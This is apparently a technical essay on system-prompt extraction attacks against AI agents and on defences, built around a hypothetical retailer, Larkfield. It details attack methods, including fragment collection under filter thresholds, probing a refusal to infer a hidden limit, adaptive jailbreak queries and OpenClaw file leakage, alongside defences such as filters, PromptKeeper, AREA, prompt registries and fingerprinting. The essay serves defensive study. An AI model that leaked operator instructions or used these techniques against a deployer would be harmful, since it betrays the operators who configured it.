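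For a long prompt, the simple formula is true but nearly useless, because it leaves out the prompt's length. At ε = 0.1 and half a bit per reply, it gives a minimum of seven queries for Larkfield's 2,000 bits, while the string bound gives 3,598. *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts private data from language models, nevertheless uses the formula to infer leakage from how quickly errors fall as queries accumulate, and estimates more than one bit per query for GPT-5.4. That estimate has the same problem, because the speed at which errors fall also depends on how reliable the replies are.

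### What the experiments measured

The flaw in the proof does not invalidate the experiments, which tested whether attacks need fewer queries when replies leak more. Kaneko and Baldwin used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tested system-prompt extraction, jailbreaking and "relearning", which tries to recover text a model was trained to forget. A prompt extraction succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording through the longest common subsequence. They stopped each attack at 2,000 queries.

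They compared four levels of disclosure. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, the answer with token probabilities (how likely the model rated each token it produced), or all three. The fixed attack paraphrased an opening request until one version worked. One adaptive attack adjusted a string of tokens at the end of the request, keeping changes that made a compliant answer more likely. The other passed each refusal to a second model, which rewrote the request.

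For adaptive attacks, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to leakage. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, and the seven models' average slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For the fixed attack, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. This is expected, because an attacker who ignores the extra signals gains nothing from them. In one of the tests behind the adaptive slopes, DeepSeek-R1's slope differed significantly from −1 (*p* = 0.039), contrary to the paper's summary, but one such result among so many tests means little.

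According to the paper's abstract, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. These counts pool three kinds of attack. For system prompt extraction alone, the paper gives only points on a graph, which it describes as following the same slope as the rest. It is also unclear how many models that result covers, because the paper's description of its set-up lists prompt extraction for the five OLMo and Llama models and only jailbreaking for the other two, while its results refer to all three attacks on all seven. The experiments therefore support an inverse relation for prompt extraction, but the counts in the abstract are not specific to it. JustAsk succeeded within a few turns, which shows how much such counts vary with the attack and the definition of success.

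Larkfield also cannot put the measured leakage into the string bound, because Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much each reply revealed about a success label (whether the attack had worked), not about the prompt's text. A label with two values carries at most one bit, whereas a reply containing a paragraph of the prompt may carry hundreds. Part of the inverse relation between measured leakage and the number of queries needed may also be automatic. When successes are rare, the label has little entropy, so measured leakage must be low, and the attacker needs many attempts.

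The estimates also err towards understating leakage, which would lead a defender to overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. The researchers trained a small model to estimate the information leaked, using three methods that are each meant to give a lower bound, and took the highest result. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, calls the estimates conservative, which is true of the amount leaked but not of the number of queries needed. To guarantee a minimum number of queries, Larkfield would need an upper limit on what any possible question could extract, and no finite set of test questions can provide that.

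### Why the meaning costs less than the wording

Many attackers would be satisfied with the rules in different words. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) covers this situation under the name of approximate recovery. Suppose that any guess counts as correct for up to *M* of the *K* candidate prompts, because they all have the same meaning. The attacker then only has to find the right group, and the bound becomes

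*N* ≥ ((1 − ε)·log₂(*K*/*M*) − 1) ÷ *I*.

Suppose that 1,700 of the 2,000 unknown bits in Larkfield's prompt concern the choice of words and 300 concern what the rules require. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants only the rules needs 269 bits instead of 1,799. At half a bit per reply, the minimum falls from 3,598 queries to 538, which would take one account 27 days and ten accounts three days. The split between wording and substance is invented, but the rules take fewer bits than the full text for any prompt that could express its rules in more than one way. A single rule takes even fewer, such as 9 bits for the refund limit. A daily allowance that seems safe for the full text may therefore offer little protection for the rules.

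### Limits on queries and on what they reveal

MBZUAI's article calculates the most an attacker can learn in a period by multiplying the number of queries allowed by the leakage per query. At 20 queries a day, Larkfield would release up to 10 bits per account per day if each reply leaked half a bit, and up to 400 bits if each leaked 20. Halving the allowance slows the attacker as much as halving the leakage per query, but it affects every customer, whereas leakage can sometimes be reduced without affecting customers.

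Token probabilities are an obvious thing to remove, since someone asking about a cracked lamp has no use for them. The case for hiding the model's reasoning is nearly as strong, because the reasoning may quote the rule the agent is applying. Kaneko and Baldwin's pooled results suggest that access to either signal can substantially reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Li and colleagues also found that an older extraction attack was less accurate when users saw only the final answer. Even with both signals hidden, the answer itself can still leak a full copy of the prompt.

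Operators can also make the model's output less random. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the settings that control randomness, measured leakage fell and attacks took more queries. For prompt extraction, this probably helps most against an attacker who repeats a question hoping for a different answer. It would not help if the most likely answer were a copy of the prompt.

A more drastic method is to withhold some replies at random. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes returning an empty reply with a certain probability to bound the expected leakage to an attacker with a limited number of queries. If Larkfield did this to a random half of all queries, it would halve the average leakage and roughly double the number of queries an extraction needs. It would also leave half its customers' messages unanswered, so the method makes sense only for queries that already look suspicious.

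That leaves the rate limit, which an attacker can get around by opening more accounts. Larkfield would have to cut each account to two queries a day to hold an attacker with ten accounts to the original 180 days, but a customer with a difficult return might need ten queries in a day. It would be better to make it harder to open many accounts, for example by requiring an order number before the agent discusses refunds. An attacker could still buy ten lamps, but each extra account would then cost money, and the orders might share a payment card or delivery address, which would let Larkfield apply one limit to all of them.

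## Deciding what the prompt may contain and hardening the rest

Limits on queries and accounts slow an attacker down, but the attacker can keep trying while the text they want stays in the prompt. A model can't output prompt text it never received, so Larkfield should first remove everything that would hurt the company if it leaked, and only then choose defences for the rest.

### Sorting the contents

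A prompt like Larkfield's can mix six kinds of content, and for each the company has to decide how much the model really needs.

| Content | What the prompt may hold | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Nothing | Adds the password or key when a tool runs |
| Personal data | Nothing permanent | Fetches the logged-in customer's own record |
| Access rules | A line the agent can use to explain a refusal | Checks who is asking before it returns an order or document |
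| Tool descriptions | The tools and parameters this agent uses | Rejects arguments outside fixed limits |
| Business logic | Guidance that calls for judgement, such as how to tell damage from wear | Applies refund limits, escalation triggers and fraud checks |
| Style | All of it | Nothing |

Credentials are the easiest item to keep out of the model's context. Larkfield's software sends the emails that the model writes, so it can supply the email service's password when it sends them.

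Removing the $60 refund limit from the prompt takes more work. Larkfield would have to build a refund tool that receives every claim and either approves it or refers it to staff. The prompt would then no longer need the limit or the fraud criteria, and a customer who talked the agent into requesting $500 would still get only what the tool allows. But the agent could no longer tell customers in advance whether a claim would go through, and a manager who wanted to change the limit might need a programmer.

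Access rules belong in code too. If the only protection for internal staff notes in the document store is a prompt instruction not to quote them, one persuasive message may be enough to extract them. A search tool that excludes the notes from customer conversations protects them whatever the model does.

### What 1,200 applications gave away

Many developers have not done this sorting. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category, collected extraction queries from public security forums, and sent each query to each application ten times.

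When the researchers could reach the developer, they asked whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies had the same content and two researchers independently agreed that it was one. The second method is weaker because a model can invent the same thing repeatedly, and the paper doesn't report how many leaks the developers confirmed. But these platforms let developers write system prompts, so the study largely avoids a problem with JustAsk, which is that some of its 41 models may have had no prompt to leak.

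Leak rates ranged from 81% on one platform to 93.5% on another. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Yang and colleagues rightly conclude that such instructions offer limited protection, but this figure doesn't show that they are useless. About 553 leaking applications had the instructions and 511 didn't, and the study doesn't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them. At most, the instructions cut the leak rate from 100% to 80%, which would be the case if all 136 had them. If none did, every application with the instructions leaked.

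Besides the application's rules, some leaked prompts contained information that should have been left out. About 4.7% exposed private documents from the application's knowledge base, and 2.9% exposed the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address. Access secrets appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the prompt so that the agent could plan routes. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported the leak. Developers could have avoided the other leaks too, since an application doesn't need its developer's home address, for example, to answer questions.

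### Files that the agent loads

The inventory also has to cover any file whose contents end up in the context. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its instructions in files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, and its memory in others. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*, the developer Lucas Valbuena tested it with the security tool ZeroLeaks, which scored it 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini, 84% of extraction attempts succeeded, and the first attempt revealed the full system prompt. Valbuena warned that anyone who could talk to such an agent could also get its tool configuration and memory files.

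These scores come from one scanner testing one tool, with models from late 2025. The range from 2 to 39 suggests that the choice of model matters, although even the best score was poor. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that researches security for the US government, describes a further danger in OpenClaw. An attacker who can read the agent's configuration files can collect the credentials for every service connected to it.

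The Decoder recommends keeping secrets in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and in tool calls instead of in the instruction files. This works for an agent like Larkfield's, which can't read the variables. An agent that can run shell commands can often print these variables, so the secret must be kept in a separate program that the agent can call but can't inspect.

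### Instructions to keep the prompt secret

For text that stays in the prompt, the easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this helps by running their attack on four models whose system prompts they knew. They compared no protection, a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and an "attack-aware" text of about 2,500 characters that listed JustAsk's families of probes and included a refusal for the model to use. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt.

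| Model | No protection | One sentence | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence reduced similarity by 6% on average, and the long text reduced it by 18%. On Claude, the single sentence seems to have increased similarity slightly, though a difference of 0.016 may well be noise.

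It is hard to say how much of the remaining 0.587 is real leakage. The test prompts were generic, with a few principles about being helpful and honest and a list of things to refuse, so a model could score well by describing its training. In *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), which used a different embedding model, a model with no system prompt scored 73 for similarity out of a maximum of 100. Zheng and colleagues give no equivalent baseline, so the long instruction may have removed more than 18% of the avoidable leakage.

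However, the trial favoured the defender, because the long text described the techniques the attacker went on to use. The text also has drawbacks that the trial didn't measure. At 2,500 characters, it would lengthen Larkfield's prompt by more than half, and an agent primed to suspect requests for "documentation" may refuse a customer who wants a product manual. If the text leaks, the attacker learns which approaches Larkfield expects. Yang and colleagues found security rules of this sort in 0.8% of leaked prompts.

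### Filters on the reply

A filter in Larkfield's own software doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The simplest version blocks any reply that shares a long enough run of words with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter like this in their 2023 study and acknowledged that an attacker can get past it by asking the model to rephrase the prompt.

A reply such as "Anything over sixty dollars needs a human decision" could give away Larkfield's refund rule without copying any phrase from the prompt. Translated or encoded replies get past the filter for the same reason. A patient attacker can also ask for small pieces. If the filter looks for runs of 12 tokens, an attacker who gets ten at a time can collect all 1,000 tokens in 100 replies without triggering it. Shortening the run catches more of these fragments, but also blocks harmless replies that share a phrase with the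 prompt.

Comparing meaning instead of wording helps a filter catch paraphrased leaks, but it can miss others. Jiang and colleagues tried a filter that compared the embeddings of the reply and the prompt. The embedding model had been trained mainly on English text, so the filter treated a French translation of the prompt as unrelated. A better embedding model would miss fewer translations. But a long reply about lamps that leaks one rule will still differ in meaning from the whole prompt, so its similarity score may be too low to trigger the filter.

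PromptKeeper, their own defence, doesn't compare the texts at all. It asks whether the reply looks statistically like one written without the prompt. As the model writes a reply *r* to query *q* under prompt *p*, the software records the probability of each token and takes the average of the logarithms:

*M* = average of log Pr(token | *p*, *q*, earlier tokens of *r*)

Before deployment, the operator collects values of *M* for many replies written with the prompt, and for many written without it in answer to unrelated questions. These give two reference distributions. For each new reply, the software calculates

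Λ = density of *M* among replies with the prompt ÷ density of *M* among replies without it

and lets the reply through only if Λ falls below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing what share of leaking replies may slip through. At the default of 5%, the test aims for a recall of 95%, as long as real replies resemble the samples.

The researchers tested several defences on Llama 3.1 8B with 79 prompts from the GPT Store. They used 16 extraction queries and, separately, output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from the answers to ordinary questions.

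| Defence | Similarity after extraction queries | Similarity after ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Rewriting of suspicious queries | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Embedding filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper reached the floor, shown in the last row, against extraction queries and came close against ordinary questions, where the other defences made little difference. The two defences that work on the input had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues similarly found that DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, recognised only 38.3% of their extraction queries. Many such queries ask for text without trying to override any instruction.

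### When a refusal gives the answer away

If a filter responds to a leak with an error message or a polite refusal, that response can confirm what the filter was supposed to hide. Jiang and colleagues show this with an email-writing assistant whose prompt contained a limit of 100 words. The attacker told it to repeat a sentence stating the limit, and tried different numbers between 20 and 200. The assistant repeated the sentence when the number was far from 100, but when it was close, the filter recognised a leak and returned nothing. The attacker could find the limit by noting which numbers got no reply.

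The same would happen at Larkfield if its agent repeated "the limit is $40" and "the limit is $80" but refused to repeat "the limit is $60". This happens because the filter's decision depends on whether the reply is true. An agent that refuses every request to repeat statements about its instructions reveals nothing by refusing, since it treats right and wrong guesses alike.

PromptKeeper avoids the problem by answering the query again with a dummy prompt of the same length and language but only generic content. With this defence, the assistant in the word-limit test repeated the sentence whether the guess was right or wrong. However, a customer whose harmless question triggers the filter can get a worse answer, because the second reply is generated without any information about Larkfield's business. It might promise a refund that the company doesn't offer. Larkfield could include its public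 refund policy in the dummy prompt, which would make such mistakes less likely without revealing anything a customer can't already read.

### Replacing the readable prompt

Another approach is to make the prompt worthless to whoever extracts it. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, search for a substitute prompt *s*′ that produces the same replies as the original *s*. Starting from random content, an algorithm adjusts *s*′ to minimise

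Σ difference(reply to *u* under *s*, reply to *u* under *s*′),

where the sum runs over a set of sample queries *u*.

In the "hard" version, the substitute consists of ordinary tokens. It looks like gibberish but still contains clues to the original prompt. One substitute for an instruction to use a pirate accent included the word "pirate". When the researchers added a penalty for readable text, the clues became fainter, but the replies also became less similar to those produced with the original prompt.

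In the "soft" version, the operator feeds the model lists of numbers in place of the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. These numbers needn't correspond to any words, so the model has no readable instructions to repeat. On one set of questions, replies under the soft substitute had an average similarity of 0.82 to replies under the original prompt, compared with 0.80 between two sets of replies under the original. The prompts tested were short instructions of about ten tokens, mostly about style. A prompt with hundreds of tokens of rules is harder to replace, because the algorithm only preserves behaviour that the sample queries bring out. For example, if no sample query mentions a cracked lamp, the substitute may lose the rule about cracked lamps.

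Even a perfect substitute would hide only the wording, since a customer could still find the refund limit by submitting claims.

### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues wanted to keep the readable prompt and make the protective instruction work better, so they first looked at why it fails. They combined ten system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 attacks on each of three small open-weight models. For each of the 200,000 combinations per model, they measured how the model divided its attention between the instruction and the attack as it wrote:

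defence attention ratio = *A*(instruction) ÷ (*A*(instruction) + *A*(attack)),

where *A* is the average attention per token. The ratio tended to be lower in successful extractions than in failed ones, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. They call this "attention drift".

Their explanation starts with the scores a model gives earlier tokens, which it then converts into shares of attention. Tokens in the attack score slightly higher because they are closer to what the model is about to write, and the conversion uses an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. This is plausible, but the published averages support only a mild effect. With the averages for Llama 3.1, the researchers' own approximation gives attack tokens about 19% more attention than the same number of instruction tokens. The near-total loss of attention to the instruction in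 their illustrated example would need something more, such as a few tokens with very high scores.

AREA, short for attention re-anchoring, adds eight trained lists of numbers immediately after the protective instruction. Training leaves the model and the original prompt untouched and adjusts only these lists to minimise

*L* = λₜ*L*ₜ + λ_b*L*_b + λᵤ*L*ᵤ.

The first term falls as attention from the reply's first token to the instruction increases. The second falls as the model becomes more likely to answer attacks with a fixed refusal, and the third as its replies to ordinary questions become more like those it gave before. The λ weights control the balance between protection and usefulness. Protection got worse when the researchers removed the attention term, which is better evidence that attention matters than the correlation alone. It got slightly worse still when they removed the refusal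 term instead.

Training takes about nine minutes on one high-end processor and has to be repeated for each new prompt, so replacing prompts often takes more computing time.

### Protection against usefulness

To compare the defences, Yang and colleagues built LeakBench, a benchmark with 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 attack queries for each of three small models, and about 5,000 ordinary queries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how useful the replies to ordinary queries were. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SysVec, a defence related to soft obfuscation, inserts the prompt's effect into the model's middle layers.

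| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Soft obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

An instruction preserves usefulness but gives the prompt little protection, while the two defences that remove the readable prompt protect it well but reduce usefulness. AREA comes close to the best result on both protection and usefulness. It also preserved usefulness in a trial with three agents, including one with a long set of rules that lost much of its function under obfuscation.

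PromptKeeper's result is puzzling because it reduced similarity to the floor when its developers tested it on the same model. In LeakBench, it did better on the other two models, with leakage of about 2.5, but it made replies less useful on all three. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the variety of ordinary replies in their benchmark, which leads the statistical test to flag some of them as leaks. They don't explain why it missed so many real leaks on Llama 3.1. An operator will probably need to tune the test on its own prompt and traffic.

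AREA was tested by its own designers, which gave it an advantage, but they also report its limits. In one experiment, a second model used up to 500 queries per prompt, revising its attacks based on the replies. Leakage rose only slightly when the attacker had to judge the replies without knowing the prompt. When the researchers instead used the true prompt to select the most revealing replies, similarity reached about 0.67 after 90 rounds, or 450 queries. In the standard test, similarity was 0.13 with AREA and 0.68 with only a protective instruction.

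They treat this as an upper bound, since a real attacker can't check replies against the true prompt. But a patient attacker who keeps all 450 replies has the best one, and may recognise it when other replies support it. Ten accounts sending 20 queries a day each could collect that many in three days. Most of what leaked was paraphrase, which is enough for an attacker who wants the rules. Giving less weight to usefulness in training restored some of the protection.

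### What Larkfield can use

Larkfield rents its model through an API, which rules out most of the stronger defences. AREA and soft obfuscation need access to the model's input embeddings, and PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many commercial services don't provide. A company that runs an open-weight model itself, or a platform that hosts other people's agents, can use all three.

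Larkfield can still move its secrets and limits into code, keep a short instruction against reciting the prompt, and filter replies in its own software. The filter should decode and translate replies, then compare them with the prompt for both shared wording and shared meaning. When it finds a match, the software can use PromptKeeper's second step and regenerate the reply from a prompt that contains only public policy, so the attacker sees no refusal to learn from. The email tool still needs a separate check.

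## Versioning, marking and replacing the prompt

Suppose a page of Larkfield's refund instructions gets past its filters and turns up on a public forum. The company needs to know which version of the prompt the page came from, who had access to that version and whether the agent still uses it. To find out, it needs a record of every version of its system prompt.

Such a record can help Larkfield trace a leak to whoever held the copy, date the leak, make stolen knowledge obsolete by changing the prompt, and notice unapproved edits to it. Tracing works only if different recipients hold different copies, and dating works only if the text changes over time. Stolen rules become obsolete only when the rules themselves change. To catch an unapproved edit, Larkfield needs little more than a reliable record of the text it approved.

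### Keeping a registry

A prompt registry is a database with one entry for each version. Larkfield's entry for version 14 might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | v14 | Labels each conversation in the agent's logs |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of the full text | Shows whether the running text is the approved text |
| Changes | New wording on damage; one fraud check now in code | Shows what a comparison with v13 would reveal |
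| Author and approver | Two different employees | Makes it harder for one person to change the agent alone |
| Deployment times | 3 March, 09:00, to 2 April, 09:00 | Dates a leak |
| Recipients | Model provider, translation contractor, test team | Lists who could have leaked it |
| Canaries | A different planted web address for each recipient | Links an alarm to one copy |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a text. Changing one comma in the prompt changes the hash completely, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice write a second prompt with the same hash. Larkfield should hash everything it adds to the context as instructions, including the tool descriptions, but leave out details that vary between customers, such as names and dates.

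To release version 15, one employee proposes the change and another approves it. Larkfield runs the new version on a fixed set of test conversations, including some about cracked lamps. If the results are good, it gives the version to 5% of accounts for two days and then to everyone. Choosing by account instead of by conversation keeps a customer from getting different answers from one chat to the next.

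If refunds start to go wrong, Larkfield can return everyone to version 14, which is called rollback. But if the company replaced version 14 because it had leaked, going back makes the stolen copy accurate again. The registry should mark leaked versions as unfit for rollback, and Larkfield should keep a tested spare version.

Larkfield should delete retired versions from the live servers but keep them in the registry, since stolen text may surface months later. The registry therefore holds every prompt the company has used, and anyone who broke into it could take them all. The registry needs tighter access controls than the agent, and it should never share a document store with the agent's help articles.

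The deployment times help date a leak. If the forum post contains a sentence that first appeared in version 14, someone copied it after 9:00 on 3 March or got it from a person who saw the draft. The latest possible time is less certain, because a thief could have taken version 14 from an old log after Larkfield withdrew it. A paraphrase is even harder to date. If the post mentions only that staff review refunds above $60, a rule that has stood since version 3, it could have come from any of a dozen versions.

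### Edits that nobody approved

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

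This is xAI's own account, and it doesn't name the person or explain how they got around the review. But a hash check can catch the failure it describes. Before each run, the software compares the hash of the instructions it is about to send with the approved hash. If they differ, it uses the last approved version and alerts someone. An edit at 3:15 a.m. would then fail the check at the next customer's message, unless the same person could also change the approved hash. Larkfield should therefore give control of the prompt and the registry to different people.

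Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a weaker check of the same kind, because they can extract the running prompt and compare it with the published one. Users had done something similar in February 2025, when they got Grok to show an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation. The company, whose own controls had missed the edit, removed it.

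A third incident shows why the hash has to cover the assembled instructions and not just a stored file. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI traced them to an update to code that ran before the model. The update had brought deprecated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. This could happen without a change to the main prompt file, so a hash of that file alone might have stayed the same.

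### What rotation makes obsolete

Rotation means replacing the deployed prompt with a new version on a schedule or after a suspected leak. It is appealing because the company can do it without access to the model's internals. How well it works depends on how much of the new version an attacker can already guess.

Take the 2,000 unknown bits assumed earlier for Larkfield's prompt. An attacker starting from nothing needed at least 90 queries at 20 bits per reply, allowing a 10% chance of error. Now suppose that this attacker has a full copy of version 14, and that version 15 contains 200 new bits. The same bound gives

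(0.9 × 200 − 1) ÷ 20 = 8.95,

or nine queries. At half a bit per reply, the minimum falls from 3,598 queries to 358. One account with 20 queries a day could in principle make up the difference in 18 days, and ten accounts could do it in two.

If an approximate match is enough, the attacker may not need any new queries. At 2 bits per token, 200 bits correspond to 100 changed tokens, so the old copy may still contain 900 of the current prompt's 1,000 tokens in the right order. That meets the 90% threshold Zhang and colleagues used for an approximate match.

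Rotation can outpace an attacker only if the prompt gains unknown bits faster than the replies give them away:

new bits per version ÷ days between versions > queries per day × bits per query.

With monthly versions of 200 new bits each, the left side is about 6.7 bits a day. One account that makes 20 queries a day and learns half a bit from each can collect up to 10 bits a day. Ten accounts can collect up to 100, and to stay ahead of them Larkfield would have to replace the whole prompt about every 18 days. These figures assume the attacker learns as much as possible, so a real attacker would probably fall behind sooner. But if the agent sometimes recites whole paragraphs, no practical replacement schedule is fast enough.

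Larkfield could have a model reword the prompt every day. That would change many of the 1,700 bits that concern wording but none of the 300 that concern the rules, so someone who had learned that staff review refunds above $60 would still be right. To make that knowledge obsolete, the company would have to change the limit itself. Even a whole-dollar limit drawn at random from $50 to $70 has only 21 possible values, and a customer could find it with five well-chosen claims. Honest customers might also reasonably object to a limit that moved.

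Rewording may still interfere with some extraction methods. PLEAK, the attack by Hui and colleagues, keeps the text that several replies share, so it would have less to keep if the prompt's wording changed every session. JustAsk compares replies by meaning, so rewording would probably affect it much less. Zhang, Li, Yang and their colleagues did not test either prediction directly, since they all attacked prompts that stayed the same throughout.

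In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack with Polymorphic Prompt* (2025), Wang and colleagues randomise the markers that separate the user's text from the operator's instructions, so an attacker who wants to end the user's section early and add a command can't predict which marker to imitate. This supports randomisation as a defence against injection, but it provides little evidence about extraction, where the attacker asks the model to repeat the structure and doesn't need to guess it.

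Prompt membership inference tests whether another service is running a particular prompt. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin and colleagues put the same questions to the suspect service and to a model running the known prompt. They convert the replies into embeddings and test whether the two groups differ more than random regroupings of the same replies would. Even small changes to a prompt can shift the replies enough to detect. Larkfield could use the method to check whether a rival had copied version 14, but it wouldn't learn how the rival got the prompt or whether rotation had slowed them down. An attacker could use the same test to find out when Larkfield had changed versions.

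### How quickly outsiders catch up

Some system prompts became public within days of a product's release. Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on Tuesday 7 February 2023, and the next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, extracted its initial instructions. By Friday, Ars Technica reported, his original request had stopped working, but he soon got the text again by another method. Microsoft later confirmed that the instructions were genuine. In May 2025, Willison published notes on Claude 4's system prompt three days after the model's release. The notes included leaked tool instructions that Anthropic had left out of its published version.

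These cases overrepresent successful attacks, because many people try to extract famous products' prompts and nobody reports failed attempts. Larkfield's agent would attract less attention. But even replacing the prompt weekly would have left Bing's first prompt exposed for most of the week. Liu's second success also shows that blocking one request doesn't make the prompt secret again.

A new version can also help the attacker, who can compare it with the old one. If version 15 adds a sentence telling the agent not to put its damage criteria in a table, the attacker learns that asking for a table used to work, and may try a list. Security researchers similarly compare conventional software before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed. Larkfield can make this harder by rewording unrelated paragraphs in the same release, so that the important change is one of fifty. Making the fix in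 code would be better, because a copy of the prompt wouldn't show it.

### Marking each copy

Rotation produces differences between versions over time. Larkfield can also introduce differences between copies of the same version, so that a leaked text points to the person or company that had it. Suppose the prompt contains twelve places where either of two wordings would do, such as "member of staff" or "colleague". Each place carries one bit, and together they give

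2¹² = 4,096

distinguishable copies. The translation contractor gets one combination and the test team another, and the registry records which. Customers can have marked copies too, if the software gives each account its own combination whenever it runs the agent.

Part of the text may be enough to trace a leak. A leaked passage containing four of the twelve choices narrows 4,096 possible copies to 256. With 20 recipients and marks chosen at random, each innocent recipient's copy has a one-in-16 chance of matching the passage, so on average about one of the 19 would match by accident. Treating a partial match as a reason to investigate is therefore safer than treating it as proof.

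The wording has to be harmless as well as distinctive. Two phrases that mean the same to a reader can still lead a model to behave slightly differently, and Larkfield can't test all 4,096 prompts. It can test both options at each of the twelve places and then a sample of combinations. Unusual phrases make better evidence than common ones, but they are easier for an attacker to notice.

Paraphrasing removes these marks. Someone who rewrites the refund rules in their own words has no reason to keep "colleague", and a model may change the word while reciting the prompt. Only one of the 41 recoveries by Zheng and colleagues counted as verbatim, and most of what leaked past AREA was paraphrase. Marks are therefore likely to work better against someone who copies a file, such as a contractor, than against someone who extracts the text through the agent.

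A mark that changes the agent's behaviour can survive rewording, though a careful thief would delete it. Larkfield might tell its agent that an invented lamp, the Orrin 7, went out of production in 2019. If a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, the rival has probably copied the instruction. The mark also helps to distinguish a stolen prompt from one that somebody inferred from the agent's ordinary answers, which would never mention the Orrin 7 because no customer has reason to ask about it.

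Two recipients who compare their copies can find the marks wherever the copies differ, and can choose either wording there. Two random combinations differ in six of the twelve places on average. The pair can't spot the marks in the other six, where their copies match, so those marks stay. Larkfield could look for pairs of recipients who could have produced the resulting text between them. But with 20 recipients, random marks and random choices by the two culprits, about 12 pairs that include at least one innocent recipient would fit as well as the guilty pair.

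Collusion-resistant fingerprinting codes arrange the marks so that a mixed copy can still be traced to someone who contributed to it. The standard assumption, set out by Boneh and Shaw in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1995), is that colluders can alter only the marks on which their copies differ. Tardos's code, from *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), randomly sets how common each wording will be at each marked place, then assigns wordings to recipients using those odds. When a copy leaks, each recipient gains points for sharing its rarer wordings and loses points for differing from it. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, while at least one colluder is very likely to score high, however the group mixed its texts.

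The difficulty is length. To resist *c* colluders with a probability of at most ε of accusing any given innocent recipient, Tardos's code needs

*m* = 100 × *c*² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

places, where the brackets mean rounding up. For two colluders and ε = 0.001, that is 100 × 4 × 7 = 2,800 two-way choices, in a prompt of about 750 words. Later researchers shortened these codes considerably, but even a twentieth of the length would be 140 choices. The codes suit films and large data files better than prompts. A patient attacker with ten accounts also holds ten marked copies, so a scheme that marks by account has to expect collusion from the start.

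### Marks that a reader can't see

Hidden characters can carry far more information than a choice between synonyms. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) studied ways to hide an identifier in a document so that an AI service could recognise the document when someone uploaded it. The service's filter looks for the identifier before the text reaches the model, checks it cryptographically, and blocks or reports the upload.

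The first method marks an existing document by replacing ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones, inserting zero-width characters, or swapping Latin letters for near-identical letters from other alphabets. The second uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and also adds hidden characters.

Both methods allowed full recovery of the identifier after ordinary handling and after text clean-up. Recovery from the decoy documents was still 97% after transformations meant to remove the marks, but a bad combination of layers reduced it to zero. The cryptographic check produced no false positives. In a staged ransomware attack, malware sent stolen files to a language model for analysis, and the filter blocked the marked files before any encryption began.

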